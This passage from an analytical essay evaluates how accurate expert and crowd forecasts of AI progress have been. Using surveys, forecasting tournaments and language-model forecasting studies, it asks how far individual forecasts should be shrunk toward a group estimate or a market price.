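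He then tested whether altered forecasts would have scored better. Making every wait 1.5 times longer worsened the score to about 0.27, and making every wait 1.5 times shorter worsened it to 0.29. (The medians in his table give about 0.25 for the shorter waits, so it is doubtful how much shortening them worsened the score.) As of early 2023, then, the experts' dates needed no large correction in either direction overall. But this result combined opposite errors. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

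### Shuffled dates

Levermore also reassigned the forecasts at random among the milestones, so that the laundry milestone, for example, might get the dates forecast for poker. The score worsened to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest. If they did, pulling all the milestones toward a common date would lose useful information.

The shuffle exaggerates that loss because shuffled forecasts are as spread out as the originals but carry no information, so they are confident about the wrong tasks. Shrinkage makes forecasts less confident, so a fairer comparison is a forecast that gives every milestone the same probability. Under Levermore's rounding, the experts' average probability was 21%. The table below, calculated from his published medians, shows the result of moving each milestone's probability toward that figure.

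| Forecast for each milestone | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Experts' median answer (w = 1) | 0.213 |
| w = 0.65 | 0.207 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.208 |
| 21% for every milestone (w = 0) | 0.225 |
| Experts' answers shuffled, average over all possible shuffles | 0.267 |

Ignoring every difference between the milestones worsens the score by only 0.012, and keeping about two-thirds of each difference would have scored slightly better than keeping all of it. Levermore's figure of 0.31 came from a single unlucky shuffle, as only about one shuffle in six scores that badly. About one in nine scores at least as well as the experts did, so luck could explain their apparent knowledge of which tasks were easier.

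The best value of w, 0.65, was found in hindsight and has a standard error of about 0.39, so it is compatible with both full shrinkage and none. It also depends heavily on poker, the only milestone to which the experts gave a 90% chance. Without poker, the best w is 0.45.

Nobody appears to have published a scoring of the survey's forecasts at ten years, a mark it reached in the summer of 2026. Only 8 of the 32 median dates had passed when Levermore scored the forecasts, and 28 have passed now. Anyone scoring them now would have to reassess all 22 milestones that he counted as unmet, because AI has advanced a great deal since early 2023.

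Ten years is also the shortest horizon in the fixed-years form of the question, which Levermore couldn't score. For writing a top-forty song, people who gave years put even odds on it happening within 10 years, while people who gave probabilities put the chance at 27.5%. The first group scores 0.25 whether or not AI met the milestone in time, while the second scores 0.53 if it did and 0.08 if it didn't. Repeating the comparison for every task would give the first real evidence on which form of the question makes the better target.

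### The 2022 tournament

Levermore had no individual scores, so his exercise can't show whether the group did better than its members. The Forecasting Research Institute did have individual scores from the persuasion tournament it organised in 2022. On the first 38 outcomes, it found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation of their scores. If the scores follow a normal curve, the median forecast was at about the 84th percentile, and around one participant in six beat it. We can't tell from this result how many of them would do so again.

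A large part of this advantage is arithmetic, because the variance identity guarantees it for a mean, and a median usually behaves much like one. Levermore notes that random guesses between 0% and 100% have an average Brier score of 0.33. The average of many such guesses is 50% on every question, which scores 0.25, so averaging removes a quarter of the error even when nobody in the group knows anything.

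The identity doesn't cover forecasts from outside the group, so the tournament's other comparison is more informative. The organisers scored two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favoured both rules somewhat, because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

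Almost everyone expected too little progress on AI. The table shows the probabilities that the two main groups gave to the results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
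| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

When the probabilities in each column are multiplied together, the experts gave this set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. That ratio overstates the evidence because all four results came from the same wave of progress in language models. If the four results count as two independent ones, the ratio falls to about 8. Even so, shrinking an AI expert's forecast toward the superforecasters' would have made it less accurate on these questions.

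Experts are not the better group to shrink toward in every field, however. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy, and the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so their AI results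 may reflect optimism that happened to be right as much as superior knowledge.

The institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so a reader also can't use these scores to decide whether to shrink worried or unworried participants' forecasts less toward the group estimate. We don't yet know whether accurate short-run forecasters will also be accurate in the long run, because none of the long-run questions has an answer.

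### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A later survey covers people who already expected rapid progress. At the turn of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people. It recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

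The review compares the median forecast with the outcome. The last column of the table adds a ratio calculated from those figures, the change that occurred divided by the change the median forecaster expected. A value above 1 means the group expected too little change.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
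| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

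A sceptic who thought that enthusiasts exaggerate might have shrunk these medians toward the starting values. That would have improved the forecasts for software fixing and public concern but worsened the other five. The group should have predicted much larger changes for Cybench and revenue. Some starting values were already out of date, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, around the time of the survey. The ratio measured from o3's scores is 0.56 for SWE-Bench Verified and 1.04 for FrontierMath, so each error stays in the same direction.

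Timing also affected who looked like an outlier. On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the outcome, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Part of the disagreement in the combined sample therefore arose because later forecasters had seen news that earlier ones had not, and an analyst who treated it as noise would set w too low.

Taking individuals at face value also means accepting their stated uncertainty. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. The share of ranges that contained it varied from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-Bench Verified, and averaged 77% over the seven questions. That average is close to 80%, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because everyone who answered the revenue question faced the same surprising outcome.

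The median forecasts looked less accurate on the yes-or-no questions. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models for cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The median forecasts gave these chances of 60%, 65% and 30% respectively, and OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time.

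### Whether people with short timelines did better

There would be reason to shrink unusually early HLMI forecasts less if the people who make them were also better at forecasting the next year or two. In the most direct comparison, from Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts on the benchmarks, but their average accuracy score was −0.014, against 0.059 for those who expected it later. Higher scores are better, and scores on the survey's leaderboard run from about −6 to 2.

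The difference is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.39). That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085, so the 95% interval for the short-timeline group's advantage runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.09. The scale is wide enough that this interval rules out any large advantage in average accuracy. But the comparison covers only the five benchmarks, where the median was often close, and not revenue, which the median underestimated by almost half and where expecting faster growth would have helped.

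The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found instead that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd rates his own March 2025 forecasts as better than most but also too slow, including his figures for what existing trends implied by the end of 2026.

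As a rough correction, Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18. If the group's forecast were five years, six months would correspond to a retained share (w) of 1 and 18 months to about 0.5. By this correction, a reader should have kept at least half of the leaders' disagreement with such a group. But the review compares groups that made different kinds of predictions, so it isolates the effect of short timelines less well than Epoch AI's comparison does.

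Results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel fit Todd's account better. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. Panelists disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030. Shrinking their forecasts toward the median would have moved them closer to a score that was reached about five years early.

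The same thing nearly happened in the spring of 2026, when the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecasts of all three groups were between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, almost nine-tenths of the growth that experts expected by December had occurred before the survey closed. The public's median of 3 hours was already too low, and there were more than seven months left for a model to add the 18 minutes needed to pass the experts' median of 3.4 hours.

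These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's. The panel's medians were too low, so members who expected more were closer to the truth. In the AI Digest survey, half the sample already expected HLMI by 2030, and respondents who expected it even sooner were not clearly more accurate. How much weight to give an early forecaster's disagreement therefore depends on the group. Part of what looks like individual insight may be an error shared by the rest of the group, which a reader could correct by moving the average.

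Single success stories are weaker evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, wrote an essay in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*, and he assesses it himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. However well the essay did, it gets attention partly because he later became famous for his forecasts. A test of whether forecasters with short timelines are more accurate would also need to include the forgotten essays from 2021.

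### James–Stein on a language model's forecasts

A language model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers, which gives researchers a measure of noise that expert surveys lack. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used this measure to apply the James–Stein estimator to real forecasts. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with web search, answer 1,587 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a continually updated test that draws on prediction markets and on datasets such as economic statistics.

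The estimator shrinks a group of quantities toward one another, so for each question Yuan and colleagues generated a cluster of related ones: the opposite event, alternatives that together cover every possible outcome, and stricter or looser versions of the same event. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%. Clusters averaged 7.2 questions, including the original. The researchers ran the forecaster ten times on every question, used the variation between runs as the noise variance, and applied the positive-part formula to the first run's answers.

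| Adjustment to a single run's forecasts | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Replace it with the mean of ten runs | −6.57% |
| Shrink toward the cluster mean, with separate noise for each question | −1.64% |
| Shrink toward zero | −1.21% |
| Shrink toward the cluster mean, standard James–Stein | −0.88% |
| Extremize, multiplying the log odds by √3 | +1.68% |
| James–Stein on the log odds | +2.31% |

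Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. By the variance identity, that gap of 0.01 is the variance among the runs, so their standard deviation is about 10 percentage points. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would cut the error by only about 7.3%. Standard shrinkage achieved about an eighth of that reduction.

The gain is small partly because the cluster mean is a poor target. A cluster contains both an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 100%, so its mean is a poor guide to how likely either is. The batting example that mixed one player's successes with another's failures had the same problem. Suppose the model gives an event a 10% chance, its opposite 90%, and five related events 20%, 30%, 40%, 45% and 50%. The cluster mean is 41%. With noise of 10 percentage points, James–Stein keeps 90% of each deviation and moves the first forecast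 only from 10% to 13%, so shrinking toward this mean does almost no good or harm, as in the batting example.

Yuan and colleagues also scored only the original question, since they had no directly observed outcomes for most of the others in its cluster. James–Stein lowers the expected total error over a whole cluster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a lower expected error on any one question, including a single milestone that a reader wants to forecast.

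Shrinking the forecasts on the log-odds scale made them worse, probably because small changes near 0% or 100% become very large on that scale. A move from 1% to 0.1% between runs counts as a bigger change than a move from 20% to 60%, so the model's most confident answers look noisy and shrinkage pulls them strongly toward the middle. The same problem could arise with experts who call a milestone nearly impossible.

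Extremizing also worsened the scores, although it had improved averaged human forecasts on Metaculus. The noise in a single run has not been averaged out, and extremizing magnifies it.

Yuan and colleagues got their best result, a 9.3% reduction, by training a smaller model to adjust the probabilities using the forecaster's reasons across each cluster. When they gave the model only the probabilities, the reduction fell to 2.7%. For human panels, this suggests that an expert's written reasons may be a better guide to how much of a disagreement to keep than the gap between two numbers.

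### Shrinking toward a market price

A prediction market's price is a more sensible target than the mean of a cluster. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a rule of this kind in April 2026, using five independent runs of a forecasting system on 400 questions from ForecastBench. The rule averages the runs' log odds and pulls the result toward the market price or the historical frequency of similar events, or toward 50% when neither is available. It pulls harder when the runs disagree:

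retained share = the larger of f and 1 − c × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the runs' log odds, f is the smallest share of the distance from the target that the rule may keep, and c sets how quickly disagreement increases the shrinkage. With f = 0.5 and c = 0.25, a question with an s of 1 would keep 75% of that distance. Murphy chose f and c by cross-validation, tuning them on all the questions but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for each question. The procedure chose f = 1 and c = 0, which means no shrinkage.

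This is weaker evidence against shrinkage than it first appears. In the main comparison, the system's instructions included the market price, so its answers were probably close to that price before the rule was applied. In a separate test without prices or historical frequencies, the only target was 50%, which contains no information about the question. Neither test pulled an independent forecast toward a well-informed target, which is the case that matters most for a reader of expert forecasts.

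Murphy's scores can be compared with those of the target alone. On market questions, the price alone had a Brier score of about 0.034 and the full system about 0.026, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions drawn from datasets, the historical frequency alone scored 0.174 and the full system 0.139, a clear improvement. The system's own evidence was therefore worth keeping when the target was only a historical frequency, but departing from a price already set by many informed people had no proven benefit.

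Averaging can dilute a well-reasoned forecast, as it did on a question about whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Five runs gave an average probability of 57%. One of them gave 28%, citing the site's use of fixed map images, which take a long time to update. The site did not make the change, so the dissenting run's Brier score was 0.08 and the average's was 0.32. Anyone who read the reasons could have seen why this run deserved more weight. But Murphy picked this case as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often the dissenter is right.

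### What carries over to human experts

The 0.88% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of what shrinkage would do for AI experts, because Yuan and colleagues shrank one forecaster's answers to different questions toward one another. Someone choosing between 7 and 50 years for HLMI has different people's answers to the same question. Their test is closer to shrinking the dates of several milestones toward one another, as in the exercise with the 2016 tasks.

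Averaging repeated answers should also help with human experts, because the benefit follows from algebra. How much it helps depends on how noisy people's answers are, and people remember what they said before. Ten answers from one expert in a single week would reflect the same beliefs and many of the same passing influences, so averaging them would remove less error than averaging ten separate runs of a model. Averaging answers from ten different experts would also cancel some of their differences of opinion.

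Differences between the questions also limit any comparison. Many ForecastBench questions resolve within weeks, and there are enough outcomes to tune a rule. An error about the pace of AI progress can affect the forecasts for every milestone on a survey for years, and neither language-model test involved a shared error of that kind.

### A test that existing panels could run

No published study appears to have tested partial shrinkage on people's forecasts of AI milestones. The evaluations described here compare medians with outcomes, medians with individuals, or one kind of forecaster with another. None tests a weight w chosen on one set of milestones against both face value and the group average on a different set.

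The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already has most of the data for such a test. The analyst would have to choose a type of expert before seeing the outcomes, because pooling everyone's deviations in a balanced panel makes the slope zero by construction. One option is the panelists who gave early AGI dates in the spring of 2026. For each question that resolves afterwards, the analyst would calculate the mean forecast of everyone else, then regress the error of that mean on the early group's deviations from it. The analyst would estimate w on half of the questions and use the other half to test whether that value predicts better than both 0 and 1.

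If w came out low, the panel's repeated question could help explain why. Noise would be the likely cause if the same people gave very different answers when asked again. If their answers were stable, it would be more likely that their settled disagreements don't predict outcomes.

Precision would be a serious problem. Suppose the mean forecast's errors have a standard deviation of one doubling, and the early group's average deviation varies by half a doubling from question to question. With n independent questions, the standard error of w is about

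1 / (0.5 × √n)

Twenty questions would give a standard error of 0.45, which is too large to distinguish face value from full shrinkage. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 400 questions, and more if the outcomes depend on the same advances. Adding panelists would not help much, because the number of outcomes limits the precision.

A more basic problem is that the early group's forecasts may always be earlier than everyone else's by the same amount. The deviations would then hardly vary, and the regression couldn't distinguish real insight in the group from a bias toward late dates in the rest of the panel. The analyst should therefore add a third forecast to the comparison, the panel average with its past bias removed. If keeping the early group's deviations beats the plain average but not the corrected one, the panel's dates needed correcting, but there was no special reason to trust the early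 group.

Older data would allow smaller versions of the test now. The AI Digest survey has 421 forecasters but only a handful of outcomes. Scoring the 2016 tasks at ten years would improve the estimate of w, which sets how far to shrink milestones toward one another. The gain would be modest, with the standard error of w falling from 0.39 to perhaps 0.34, because 15 of the 32 tasks have a median date of exactly ten years and so the experts' forecasts for them are all 50%.
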